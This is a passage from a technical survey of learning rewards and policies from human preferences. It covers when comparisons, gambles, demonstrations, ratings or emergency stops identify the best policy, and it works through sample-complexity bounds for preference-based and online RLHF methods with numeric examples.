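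The learner also has to know the link function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. The other impossibility result of Wang and colleagues drops this assumption. Here the expert prefers s1 to s2 with probability 0.7, s2 to s3 with probability 0.8, and s1 to s3 with probability 0.903. Two combinations of link function and reward fit all three numbers:

- the logistic curve, with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386;
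- a bent line, with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. The probability is 0.5 + x for a difference x of up to 0.3, and 0.8 + 0.516 × (x − 0.3) beyond that.

The bent line covers positive differences only. For a negative difference, the probability is one minus that of the opposite preference.

The proof prints probabilities of 0.39 for s1 and 0.61 for s3. Action b is always worth 0, and recomputing the values shows that these probabilities favour b under both rewards, so they don't produce the disagreement the proof requires. Swapping the two probabilities does produce it.

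| Chance that a leads to s1 | Value of a with the logistic curve | Value of a with the bent line | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 (as printed) | −0.515 | −0.105 | b in both cases |
| 0.61 (swapped) | −0.024 | 0.005 | b with the logistic curve, a with the bent line |

The theorem therefore holds, although the two actions are swapped relative to the printed text. Action a becomes the better choice once the chance of s1 passes 0.621 with the logistic curve and 0.600 with the bent line, so the two curves disagree only between those values. At 0.61, a wrong choice loses only about 1% of the difference in reward between s1 and s3.

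Other link functions can make the disagreement much wider. The expert is surer about s2 over s3 than about s1 over s2, so the gap below s2 must be larger than the gap above it. Any two gaps that satisfy this fit some increasing link function. If s2 is barely worse than s1, the agent should take action a only when s1 is almost certain. If s2 is almost halfway down, a is better as soon as the chance of s1 is slightly above one half. An agent that knows nothing about the link function can therefore be sure that b is best when the chance of s1 is 0.5 or less, but above that it can't tell which action is best.

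### Recovering the link function from more outcomes

The example leaves this much uncertainty partly because it has only three outcomes. Kallus shows that if the expert's comparisons are varied enough, a learner can recover the best policy without knowing the link function. The argument relies on differences in reward adding up: the gap from s1 to s3 is the gap from s1 to s2 plus the gap from s2 to s3.

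If the expert prefers s1 to some outcome h exactly as often as h to s2, the two reward gaps must be equal, whatever the link function, so h lies halfway between s1 and s2. The learner can use this half-step as a unit and look for outcomes one, two and three half-steps below s2. Outcome s3 is exactly three half-steps below s2 with the bent-line rewards and 3.27 with the logistic rewards. An outcome three half-steps below s2 would tie with s3 under the bent-line rewards and beat it more often than not under the logistic rewards, so the learner could tell which rewards are right.

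The guarantee requires outcomes at many different distances from each other and one link function that holds for every question. People's errors may not be so regular. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare a response that fixes an obvious spelling mistake with one that removes dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the improved response in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the two improvements the same importance.

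Zhao and colleagues add that using the right formula matters even if the expert's error rate does depend on the strength of preference. Under one alternative formula, the expert picks each response with a probability proportional to its reward, so a response with a reward of 3 beats one with a reward of 1 in 75% of comparisons. Rewards of 30 and 10 would give the same 75%. The learner can therefore infer the ratio of the rewards for two responses to the same query, but not whether that query matters more than another. Under this model too, the learner does poorly for some rewards, however many answers it collects.

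Comparisons determine less about an expert when the model of the expert is more flexible. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response an average reward and a spread, to allow for disagreement among people. Doubling all the averages and all the spreads leaves every preference probability unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine both. The paper solves this by also asking whether each response clears two fixed thresholds. If a response clears a threshold of 0 about 84% of the time and a threshold of 1 half the time, its average is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) allows the random parts of people's judgements of different options to be correlated, and proves that infinitely many such models give the same pairwise probabilities.

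### Asking about gambles and whole policies

The agent can avoid relying on the expert's mistakes by asking the expert to choose between s2 for certain and an even chance of s1 or s3. An expert who never errs takes s2 if the rewards of s1, s2 and s3 are 0.5, 0 and −1, but takes the gamble if they are 1, 0 and −0.5. One answer is therefore enough to distinguish these two sets of rewards, which no number of comparisons between individual outcomes could do.

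The idea comes from the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The learner can vary the odds of a gamble between s1 and s3 to find where the expert is indifferent between the gamble and getting s2 for certain. If that happens when the chance of s1 is 0.7, s2 lies 70% of the way from s3 to s1 in value. Each error-free answer can halve the range of possible positions, so ten answers can narrow it to about a thousandth of the distance from s3 to s1.

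A policy is also a gamble, since it produces different trajectories with different probabilities. An expert who compares whole policies by their average reward therefore supplies the missing information. This is harder than judging two clips, because the expert has to see many runs of each policy or know the odds, and then weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss.

Knox and colleagues propose that experts may judge the quality of decisions instead of their results. Such an expert prefers a run in which the agent took the better action, even if the action turned out badly. In the three-outcome example, if a is the better action, the expert prefers a run where a led to s3 over a run where b led to s2. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons of this kind identify the set of best policies, whether or not the expert makes mistakes. The expert must already know which actions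 are best, which includes knowing how likely action a is to lead to s1. A later section covers experiments on whether people judge this way.

### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

An agent doesn't need the exact reward if every reward that fits the data leads to the same best policies. Skalse and colleagues test for this by grouping rewards that would produce the same data, and separately grouping rewards that have the same best policies. The ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every group of the first kind fits inside a group of the second kind.

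They then work out which changes to a reward each kind of data fails to detect. The main ones are:

- Scaling. The learner can multiply every reward by the same positive number. Comparisons of gambles and error-free comparisons can't detect this, and it never changes the best policy.
- Moving reward between steps. Suppose the agent receives an extra 5 for reaching a doorway and loses 5 on the next step. No complete trajectory through the doorway changes its total. Comparisons of complete trajectories can't detect this, and it is also harmless.
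- Changing rewards in places the agent can never reach. This has no effect on behaviour unless the environment changes.
- Moving reward between the possible results of one action, while keeping the average the same. Demonstrations can't detect this, but comparisons of the results can.

Most kinds of data pass the test if the agent uses the learned reward to find the best policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons of trajectories fail it because they only rank the trajectories, and a ranking is not enough when results depend on chance, as the three-outcome example shows.

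Two sets of rewards that fit an expert's demonstrations equally well in one environment can favor different actions in another. Suppose action a leads to s1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise to s3, while action b always leads to s2. If the rewards for s1, s2 and s3 are 2, 1 and 0, action a is worth 1.2. It is also worth 1.2 if they are 0, 1 and 3, and b is worth 1 in both cases, so the expert's demonstrations are identical. If the probability of reaching s1 then falls to 0.3, a is worth 0.6 under the first set of rewards, which makes b better, and 2.1 under the second, which makes a better. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever the transitions differ between the two environments, a reward learned from demonstrations can be wrong by any amount. In this example, asking the expert to compare s1 with s3 directly would have distinguished the two sets of rewards.

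Using several kinds of data can reduce the ambiguity, but only if each kind reveals something that the others don't. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds leave similar ambiguities within one environment, and suggest collecting data in several environments instead. Their results assume unlimited data and an expert who behaves as the learner assumes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies what happens when the learner's assumptions about the expert are wrong. It concludes that researchers will realistically never eliminate either the ambiguity or the errors in these assumptions completely, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

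### Preferences that run in a circle

The results so far assume that the expert's answers reflect some reward function. This assumption rules out circular preferences. If an expert usually prefers A to B and B to C, A must have more reward than C, so the expert must usually prefer A to C. Real preferences can break this rule, as people's choices did in experiments from 1969 that Wang and colleagues cite.

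Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues point out in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) that a group can have circular preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose one person ranks three policies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function fits their pooled answers, and "the policy with the highest value" has no meaning.

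Much earlier work assumed a Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats every other option more than half the time. A circle like this one has no Condorcet winner. Dudík and colleagues propose the von Neumann winner instead. It is a random mixture of policies that wins at least half of its comparisons against any single policy. If w(A) is the probability that the mixture uses policy A, the condition is that, for every policy B,

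the sum over all A of w(A) × P(expert prefers A to B) ≥ 1/2.

Such a mixture always exists. In a game where two players each choose a policy and the expert's preference decides the winner, the rules treat both players alike, so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees each player a random strategy that wins at least half the time on average, whatever the opponent does. This strategy is called the von Neumann winner.

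Suppose three policies form a circle in which A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. Each policy has a 50% win rate against itself.

| Choice | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Always B | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Always C | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| A with probability 1/3, B with 1/6, C with 1/2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

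Each policy on its own loses to another one, but the mixture loses to none of them. When three policies beat one another in a circle, each policy's weight in the mixture is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Here B beats C 70% of the time, C beats A 60% of the time and A beats B 80% of the time. These margins are 20, 10 and 30 points above an even chance, so A, B and C get weights in the ratio 20 : 10 : 30.

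Another option is the Borda winner, the policy with the best average result against an opponent picked at random. Here that is A, with 57%. But if the list contains three identical copies of C, A's average falls to 50% and B becomes the Borda winner with 56%. The von Neumann winner still uses C half the time, however it divides that half among the copies. This matters for learning because a large set of policies may contain many that behave identically.

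The von Neumann winner has a drawback too, because it depends on how often a policy wins and not on how much it wins by. If the expert never errs, the rewards are 0.5, 0 and −1, and action a leads to s1 with probability 0.6, then a wins 60% of comparisons with b. That makes a the von Neumann winner, even though its value is −0.1 and the value of b is 0. When a reward function exists, Wang and colleagues equate the von Neumann winner with the best policy only if transitions are deterministic.

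### Comparisons and other kinds of expert input

Comparisons are one way to use an expert's time. The table sets them beside three others.

| Input | What one answer tells the learner | What it assumes of the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two trajectories | Which one probably has more total reward | Can judge finished behaviour, and errs in a way the learner can model |
| Demonstration | What the expert would do in each state along the way | Can perform the task, and knows where actions lead |
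| Numerical rating | How good a trajectory is, or how much better than another | Uses the numbers in the same way for every question |
| Emergency stop | That the agent should not continue what it is doing | Watches throughout, and stops bad behaviour reliably |

A demonstration usually carries more information than a comparison because it contains a series of choices. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that chooses the state from which the expert starts each demonstration. The expert is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that the probability of each action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward expected from taking that action and then acting optimally. β measures how reliable the expert is. In the three-outcome example, with values of 1.2 for *a* and 1 for *b*, the expert chooses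 *a* over *b* 55% of the time if β is 1 and 88% of the time if β is 10.

The learner has to know β, just as it has to know the link function for comparisons, because doubling β and halving every reward would produce the same demonstrations. With a perfect expert, seeing one action in each state is enough to find the best policy, but the learner can't tell how much worse the other actions are. Here too, an expert who makes occasional mistakes reveals more about the reward. The learner can also end up with a better policy than the expert's, since it can leave out the mistakes.

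The best question to ask the expert depends on whether the goal is to learn the reward or only a good policy. For a good policy, it may be enough to know that one action is worse than another in some state, without knowing by how much. Bajgar and colleagues also show how an apparently sensible earlier method can fail. With this method, the learner requests demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. In a grid with a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave, every action in the cell is equally good, so the expert acts at random there, and the learner keeps asking about the cell and learns nothing.

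Comparisons can have some of the advantages of demonstrations. In *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023), the expert judges which of two actions in the current state would turn out better if the expert took over afterwards. The learner can sometimes outperform the expert, because the expert may recognise a better action than the one they would normally take. However, the expert must predict the consequences of each action, which isn't necessary when comparing finished trajectories.

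Ratings give the strength of a preference directly, as long as the expert uses the numbers consistently. A response rated 5 out of 5 is not necessarily five times as good as one rated 1. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 answers. The participants reported that each answer took roughly 6–10% longer than a simple comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. This shows that the amounts are fairly consistent. It is weaker evidence that they measure what people value, because the model trained on amounts was also tested on amounts, and nobody had to pay.

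A learner may need only a few ratings. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that combines rankings with a number of ratings proportional to (log m)², where m is the number of strategies. The rule keeps the loss within a constant factor that doesn't depend on m.

An emergency stop requires the least from the expert but can leave the most uncertainty about the reward. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander whose supervisor stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid every stop by landing gently or by staying away from the ground, and an agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away.

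How much the stops reveal depends on when the supervisor uses them. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids all stops, but many policies do if the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state. Pronovost and colleagues measure how much the stops reveal by the largest difference in true reward between any two policies that minimize stops. In the three-outcome example, a supervisor who stops every run that reaches s3 teaches the agent to choose b, even when a has the higher value.

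Their method chooses among the policies that avoid stops by starting from an existing policy, such as one copied from demonstrations, and penalizing the agent for departing from it. They prove that the new policy triggers no more stops than the old one, and strictly fewer unless the old one already had the minimum. The lander trained this way did land, but it learned where to go from the earlier policy, since the stops showed only what to avoid.

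## Theory: how many queries and episodes are enough

Most results on what an expert's answers can reveal assume unlimited answers, but theorists also study how many answers and episodes an agent needs. An upper bound is a number that is enough for a particular method in every environment of a given class. A lower bound is a number below which no method can succeed in all of those environments. Most bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they are better guides to how the number needed grows than to the number itself.

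To put numbers into the formulas, take an MDP with S = 20 states, A = 4 actions, episodes of H = 10 steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A policy's value then lies between 0 and 10, and the agent has to find a policy whose value is within ε = 0.1 of the best.

### A lower limit from counting

A deterministic policy fixes one action for each state, so 20 states with 4 actions each give 4^20 = 2^40 policies, or about a trillion. An error-free answer to a two-way question can at best be guaranteed to halve the number of remaining policies. The agent therefore needs at least 40 answers to be sure of identifying one policy, however well it chooses its questions.

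Answers with errors carry less information. If the expert picks the better trajectory 73% of the time, as under the Bradley–Terry model when the rewards differ by 1, each answer carries at most

1 + 0.73 × log₂(0.73) + 0.27 × log₂(0.27) ≈ 0.16 bits,

so 40 bits take about 250 answers. If the trajectories in every question differ by only 0.1, the expert is right 52.5% of the time, an answer carries at most 0.0018 bits, and the agent needs about 22,000. A difference ten times smaller makes each answer almost a hundred times less informative, which is why 1/ε² appears in most upper bounds on queries.

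These figures are ten times larger if the best action may depend on the step as well as the state, as it can when little time is left. There are then 2^400 policies.

An agent that will accept a nearly best policy may need fewer answers, because it doesn't have to distinguish between policies that are almost equally good. If it rarely reaches 10 of the 20 states, its actions there barely affect the policy's value. It then only has to choose among the 2^20 policies for the other 10 states, so 20 error-free answers might be enough. A reward that depends on only a few features also helps, because many of the 2^40 policies can't be best under any weights, and the agent can ignore them from the start.

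The count also assumes that every question splits the remaining policies in half. An expert usually can't answer such a question by comparing two trajectories, so real methods need more questions.

### Asking only when possible rewards disagree

Wang and colleagues place a program, which they call a preference-to-reward interface, between the expert and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. It works as follows:

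1. The agent runs a random policy once and keeps that trajectory as a fixed standard. The interface starts with a set of candidate reward functions.
2. The learning algorithm acts in the environment and requests a reward for each new trajectory.
3. The interface calculates how far above or below the standard each candidate puts the new trajectory. If the candidates nearly agree, it returns one of their figures and the expert does nothing.
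4. If the candidates disagree, the expert compares the new trajectory with the standard many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a difference in reward and returns that.
5. The interface then discards the candidates that fit the recorded differences badly.

The learning algorithm receives numbers close to the true rewards (apart from a constant), so it needs no more episodes than usual, but it must tolerate small errors. With a separate reward for each state and action, the errors can add up over H steps, so each reward has to be accurate to about ε/H, or 0.01 in the example.

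For this case the expert compares single steps, meaning one action in one state against another. With the algorithm of Azar and colleagues, the bounds are:

- episodes: H³SA/ε², or 8 million;
- queries: H²S²A²/(α²ε²), or 64 million/α².

Here α is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible differences in reward. Single-step rewards differ by at most 1, and over that range the logistic curve has a slope of at least 0.197. The bound is then about 1.7 billion queries.

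Wang and colleagues present their methods as solving preference-based learning "with small or no extra costs". This is correct for episodes, since the same algorithm would need 8 million episodes if it could see the rewards. But it is misleading for queries, because the bound allows more than 200 per episode, while an agent that sees rewards asks none. Greater accuracy doesn't improve this ratio, because the bounds on queries and episodes both grow as 1/ε². Later in the paper, they acknowledge that the interface "incurs a large query cost".

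Part of that requirement comes from covering very general reward functions. With only 80 combinations of state and action, the agent could compare each one with the standard. A reward difference of 0.01 raises the share of times the expert picks the better option from 50% to at most 50.25%, and measuring a share that precisely takes about 40,000 comparisons. All 80 combinations would take 3.2 million comparisons, or almost 9,000 hours at ten seconds each.

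These figures also assume that the expert judges a repeated question independently each time. Wang and colleagues themselves consider this unlikely in a variant where one person ranks several copies of the same two items.

The interface is more attractive when the reward is much simpler than the environment. If the reward is a weighted sum of five known features, 5 replaces SA in the query bound, which falls to 250,000/α², or about 6.5 million. Adding states would then increase the number of episodes required but not the number of queries.

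A second algorithm by Wang and colleagues does not use the interface. In each round it finds the most optimistic combination of policy, reward and transitions that fits the data, runs that policy, and uses one query to compare the result with the standard. For comparisons of whole trajectories, the query bound grows linearly rather than cubically with the complexity of the reward, but it also depends on how hard the transitions are to learn.

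### The price of exploring for every reward

If the agent queries the expert while exploring, learning stops each time until the expert answers. The agent could instead explore first and ask all its questions afterwards, but then it has to explore without knowing which states will matter.

Jin and colleagues solve this with made-up rewards. For each state and each step of the episode, they set the reward to 1 for reaching that state at that step and 0 for everything else. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns a set of policies for reaching it. Once the agent has policies for every state and step, it repeatedly picks one at random and runs it, then estimates the transition probabilities from the results.

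The method can ignore states that are almost out of reach, because a state that no policy reaches with probability above one in a million can hardly change any policy's value. For each action in every other state, the method guarantees that the agent's data cover that state and action at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as the policy that visits them most, which is 1/1,600 in the example.

Exploring for every reward requires about S times as many episodes as exploring for one. For one known reward, the agent only needs the average value of what follows each action. If someone may choose the reward later, the agent needs the probability of each of the S possible next states, because the reward could depend on the probability it estimated worst. Jin and colleagues proved that the number of episodes needed is between H²S²A/ε² and roughly H⁵S²A/ε². *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free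 Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) settled the power of H for environments whose transitions can change from step to step.

| What the agent knows about the reward | Episodes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The reward itself | H³SA/ε² | 8 million |
| That it comes from a small known class | H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε | 168 million |
| Nothing | H³S²A/ε² | 160 million |

Ridel and Cohen's lower bound shows that the last figure can't be improved, except by constant or logarithmic factors. Their upper bound for a small class saves a factor of S in its first term, but in this example the second term cancels the saving. The first term is larger only when ε is below 1/(HS), or 0.005. Even so, this is a large improvement on the previous best algorithm for small classes, whose corresponding term is H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε, or about 400 trillion episodes. Ridel and Cohen achieve it by replacing the separate learning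 runs with a single run whose made-up rewards change as it proceeds, which lets the agent reuse its data.

### Exploring first and asking afterwards

REGIME, the algorithm in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combines this kind of exploration with comparisons. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the expert follows the Bradley–Terry model.

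1. The agent explores without a reward until its model of the transitions is accurate enough.
2. Using the model alone, it picks a pair of policies whose average features differ in a way that earlier pairs have not covered. It repeats this until it has N pairs.
3. It runs each pair once in the real environment, which gives N pairs of trajectories.
4. Experts compare all the pairs.
5. The agent finds the weights that make the answers most probable.
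6. It works out the best policy for those weights from its model.

In step 2, the agent scores each pair of policies by squaring their difference in features and dividing by the coverage, which is how much earlier pairs differed in that direction. Suppose a robot's reward depends on distance travelled and energy used, and the agent can choose from three pairs. The first pair differs by 3 in distance only, the second differs by 2 in energy only, and the third doesn't differ at all. If the agent starts with a coverage of 1 in each direction, the distance pair scores 3²/1 = 9 and the energy pair scores 2²/1 = 4. The agent picks the distance pair, which raises the coverage of distance to 10 and lowers that pair's score to 0.9, so it picks the energy pair next.

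These scores don't depend on the expert's answers, so the agent can choose all the questions before the expert sees the first one. The agent can also reuse the trajectories to learn other rewards based on the same features.

Ignoring H and the limits on the size of features and weights, the bounds are (S²Ad + d²/α²)/ε² episodes and d²/(α²ε²) queries. An earlier algorithm that makes a query after every episode needs the larger of these two numbers for both episodes and queries. With REGIME, having 100 times as many states can multiply the number of episodes by 10,000 but doesn't change the number of queries. In environments whose transitions also depend linearly on the features, a variant of REGIME has an episode bound that doesn't depend on the number of states either.

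The theorem covers the number of episodes and questions but not computing time. Step 2 searches over all pairs of policies, which is a very large set even in the 20-state example.

### Labels at chosen points

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, also let the agent explore first. The agent then picks a state and an action from its records, and the expert labels the action good or bad instead of making a comparison. Their theorem assumes that every true reward is 1 or 0, as when a robot is learning to do a backflip and a teacher only has to judge whether each attempt succeeded.

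The agent considers the response models that fit the points chosen so far, picks the point where they could disagree most, adds it to the list, and repeats. As with REGIME, the choice depends on the points already chosen and not on the expert's answers, so the expert can label the whole list in one batch. The agent then fits a model of the expert's responses, sets the reward to 1 wherever the predicted chance of "good" is above one half, and plans with that reward.

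The query bound is H × d²/Δ², where d measures the complexity of the expert's responses and Δ is a margin such that, at every point, the expert gives the correct label with probability above 0.5 + Δ. If the expert is right at least 80% of the time at every point, Δ is 0.3. With five features and H = 10, the bound is about 2,800 queries.

The bound on the number of questions does not contain ε, so a more accurate policy needs more episodes but no more questions. This is because the agent only has to learn whether each probability is above or below one half. Once it has classified every point correctly, it knows the reward exactly. If rewards could take any value, the agent would always have finer differences to measure. Kong and Yang extend the method to rewards with a fixed number of evenly spaced levels, where the agent still only has to classify each point.

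The bound depends strongly on the margin Δ. If the expert is right only 52% of the time at the hardest points, Δ is 0.02 and the bound is 225 times higher than for an expert who is right 80% of the time. In simulations with a fixed number of questions, the average error of the learned policy was 0.05 when Δ was 0.02, and 0.005 when Δ was 0.1.

In the same simulations, the agent needed about 70 questions to get within 0.02 of the best policy when it chose the questions itself, and about 200 when it did not. Both numbers are far below the bound, but the environment was small and a program supplied the labels.

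| Method | Episodes | Queries | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-to-reward interface | H³SA/ε² | H²d²/(α²ε²) | The expert can judge the same pair afresh many times |
| REGIME (leaving out H) | (S²Ad + d²/α²)/ε² | d²/(α²ε²) | The reward is a weighted sum of known features |
| Active reward learning | H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε | Hd²/Δ² | Every action is good or bad, and the expert is right by a margin |

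In the table, d is the complexity of whatever the method has to learn from the expert. For the interface, d equals SA when each state-action pair has its own reward.

### Why lopsided comparisons teach little

Both methods that use comparisons have α² in the denominator of their query bounds, and α can be extremely small. The logistic curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. At a difference in reward of x, one divided by its slope is

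2 + e^x + e^(−x).

| Difference in reward | Chance that the expert prefers the better trajectory | 1/slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

Suppose the rewards of two good trajectories exceed that of a poor one by 5 and by 6. In 1,000 comparisons with the poor one, the first loses about seven times and the second two or three times, so the agent would need a great many such comparisons to tell which is better. If the expert compares the two good trajectories directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and a few dozen answers are usually enough.

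The number of comparisons the agent needs to estimate a difference to a given accuracy is proportional to 1/slope. A difference of 5 therefore takes about 38 times as many comparisons as a difference near zero, and a difference of 10 takes about 5,500 times as many. The bounds contain the square of 1/slope, which is 485 million at a difference of 10. They overstate the number of comparisons needed because the proofs treat every answer as if it were as unpredictable as a coin toss, whereas answers vary very little when they nearly always favor the same option. The number needed still grows exponentially with the difference, and total rewards can differ by 10 in a 10-step episode with rewards of up to 1 per step.

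One way to avoid a very large 1/slope is to ask about smaller pieces of behaviour. In a variant of REGIME, the expert compares two actions in the same state, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. The relevant difference is then the reward lost through one wrong action. In a 100-step task, total rewards might differ by 100, while an agent that recovers well might lose at most 2 from any single mistake, so 1/slope would be about 10 instead of e^100. However, the expert has to predict what would follow each action, as in the action comparisons of Sekhari and colleagues.

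### Optimism that compares the wrong pair

The choice of comparison matters most for an agent that keeps asking while it learns. Recent theory on this, which researchers call online RLHF, mostly concerns language models and treats a whole response as a single action. The problem then has no states beyond the prompt. The usual objective includes a penalty for leaving the starting policy:

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy).

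The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. The best policy picks each action with probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the action's reward. When β is 0.02, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies an action's odds by about 150.

Optimistic methods add a bonus for responses that might be very good, and the expert's answers are supposed to correct any overestimates. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that these methods can still fail, because the expert may be asked to compare a pair of responses that doesn't expose the overestimate.

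In their example, action a₀ has a reward of 1, and actions a₁ and a₂ have a reward of 0. The starting policy picks each action a third of the time. In each round, the agent draws two actions from its current policy and the expert compares them. The agent measures its optimism against a policy that mostly picks a₀.

With probability 4/9, the first comparison doesn't include a₀. The agent then doesn't know how a₁ and a₂ compare with a₀, so the optimistic estimate gives at least one of them the highest possible reward and gives a₀ zero. The new policy almost never picks a₀, and the next comparison is again between a₁ and a₂. The agent learns nothing about a₀ from this comparison, so its estimate of a₀ doesn't change.

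Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the agent loses at least 0.5 in every round after the first until round e^(r_max/β)/2, where r_max is the highest reward it considers possible. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 11,000 rounds. They note that β was around 0.01 to 0.02 in InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences. With β = 0.02 and r_max still 1, it is about 2.6 × 10²¹ rounds.

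Drawing one of the two actions from the starting policy, as some methods do, doesn't solve the problem when that policy is poor. In a second example by Li and Yan, the starting policy nearly always picks an action with a reward of 0, while the other two actions have rewards of r_max and r_max − 2. If r_max is 10, they beat the poor action 99.995% and 99.97% of the time. Because the link is so flat at these reward differences, the agent sees both actions win almost every comparison and can't tell which is better.

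Li and Yan's method draws one action from the current policy and one from the previous round's policy, and it measures optimism against the latest policy. Both actions improve as the policy does, so the comparisons stay close enough to be informative. The total loss over T rounds grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with no exponential factor, provided the starting policy isn't strongly biased against the actions people prefer. This is close to √T when β is small. Li and Yan suspect that when β is larger, the loss of any method that avoids the exponential factor must grow faster than √T.

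Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, reached a similar solution a few months earlier. Their agent keeps one comparison policy for a block of rounds, then replaces it with the policy learned in that block. They also change the bonus to favor a high chance of beating the comparison policy instead of a high possible reward.

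Their proof relies on a lemma about responses whose reward is at most 1 higher than that of the response they are compared with. The gap in reward between such a response and the best one is at most 20 × R_max times the gap in their win rates, where R_max is the range of rewards. If R_max is 10 and the response's win rate is one percentage point below the best response's, its reward is at most 2 below. The lemma no longer applies once the agent's responses are more than 1 ahead, so the comparison policy has to keep improving. Chen and colleagues note that large differences in reward are common in practice, for example when a question has a single correct answer.

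A bonus based on what the current policy is likely to produce is hard to estimate from a limited record of comparisons, and the agent may abandon rarely tried responses too early. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead use a bonus that is larger for pairs whose features past comparisons have covered poorly, much like the score REGIME uses to choose policies. In theory, the bonus still has to grow with 1/slope. The version they run replaces this factor with one scaled to the typical uncertainty of past comparisons, so the proof does not strictly cover it.

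### When greedy sampling is enough

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Its agent uses no bonus. In each round, the agent fits a reward model, draws one response from the policy that is best under that model and another from the starting policy, and gets a comparison of the two. The agent's total loss grows only with the logarithm of T.

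One way the penalty makes this possible is by keeping the agent trying every response. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, any policy that could be best picks each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times as often as the starting policy does. With β = 1, a response that the starting policy gives 10% of the time keeps a probability of at least about 3.7%.

The penalty also reduces the loss from small errors in the estimated rewards. Without it, a tiny error can switch the agent entirely from the best response to another. The penalty makes the best policy change gradually with the estimates, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error. That square shrinks roughly as 1/t after t rounds, so the total loss over T rounds grows roughly as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, which is about ln T.

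In small simulations with six actions and β = 1, greedy sampling had only a slightly higher total loss than optimism. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* that the result extends from the KL penalty to any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards at least as fast as a parabola. The loss then grows as (log T)², assuming that the available responses cover every direction in the space of features.

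The assumptions explain the apparent conflict with Li and Yan. In their first example, the optimistic agent draws both actions from its own policy and stops trying a₀. The greedy agent draws one action from the starting policy, so it still tries a₀ in at least a third of the rounds. Li and Yan's second example needs two rewards that differ by 2, which Wu and colleagues rule out by assuming all rewards lie between 0 and 1. With rewards in that range, 1/slope never exceeds 5.1, so the link is never flat.

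The greedy bound also contains a factor of e^(1/β), which accounts for the possibility that the starting policy almost never gives a response the best policy would favour. The table compares how the two bounds grow, for a million rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out all other factors.

| β | Greedy sampling: e^(1/β) × ln T | Comparing successive policies: T^((β+1)/(β+2)) |
|---|---|---|
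| 1 | 38 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 2,050 | 1,870 |
| 0.1 | 304,000 | 1,390 |
| 0.02 | 7 × 10²² | 1,070 |

Greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong. At the values of β reported for InstructGPT, however, its bound is far larger than the most an agent could lose in a million rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing. Greedy sampling may still work there, since the agent may do much better than the bound.

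The bound for comparing successive policies also has a weakness, since it grows with the square of the number of actions, one of the factors left out of the table. For a language model, every possible response counts as an action, so the bound is useful only if the agent can generalize from one response to another, which the analysis by Li and Yan does not yet cover. The greedy bound depends instead on the complexity of the set of possible reward functions, which can stay moderate even when the number of responses is enormous.

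## Experiments with a simulated expert: the 2012 trajectory queries

The bounds on query counts can reach the millions even for small problems, because they cover the worst environment in each class. In experiments, learners often need far fewer queries. In the 2012 study by Wilson and colleagues, for example, the learner mastered one task with 25 answers. The expert in that study was a program that compared each trajectory with the behaviour of a hidden target policy. The learner tried to find that policy without estimating a reward.

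### How the expert answers

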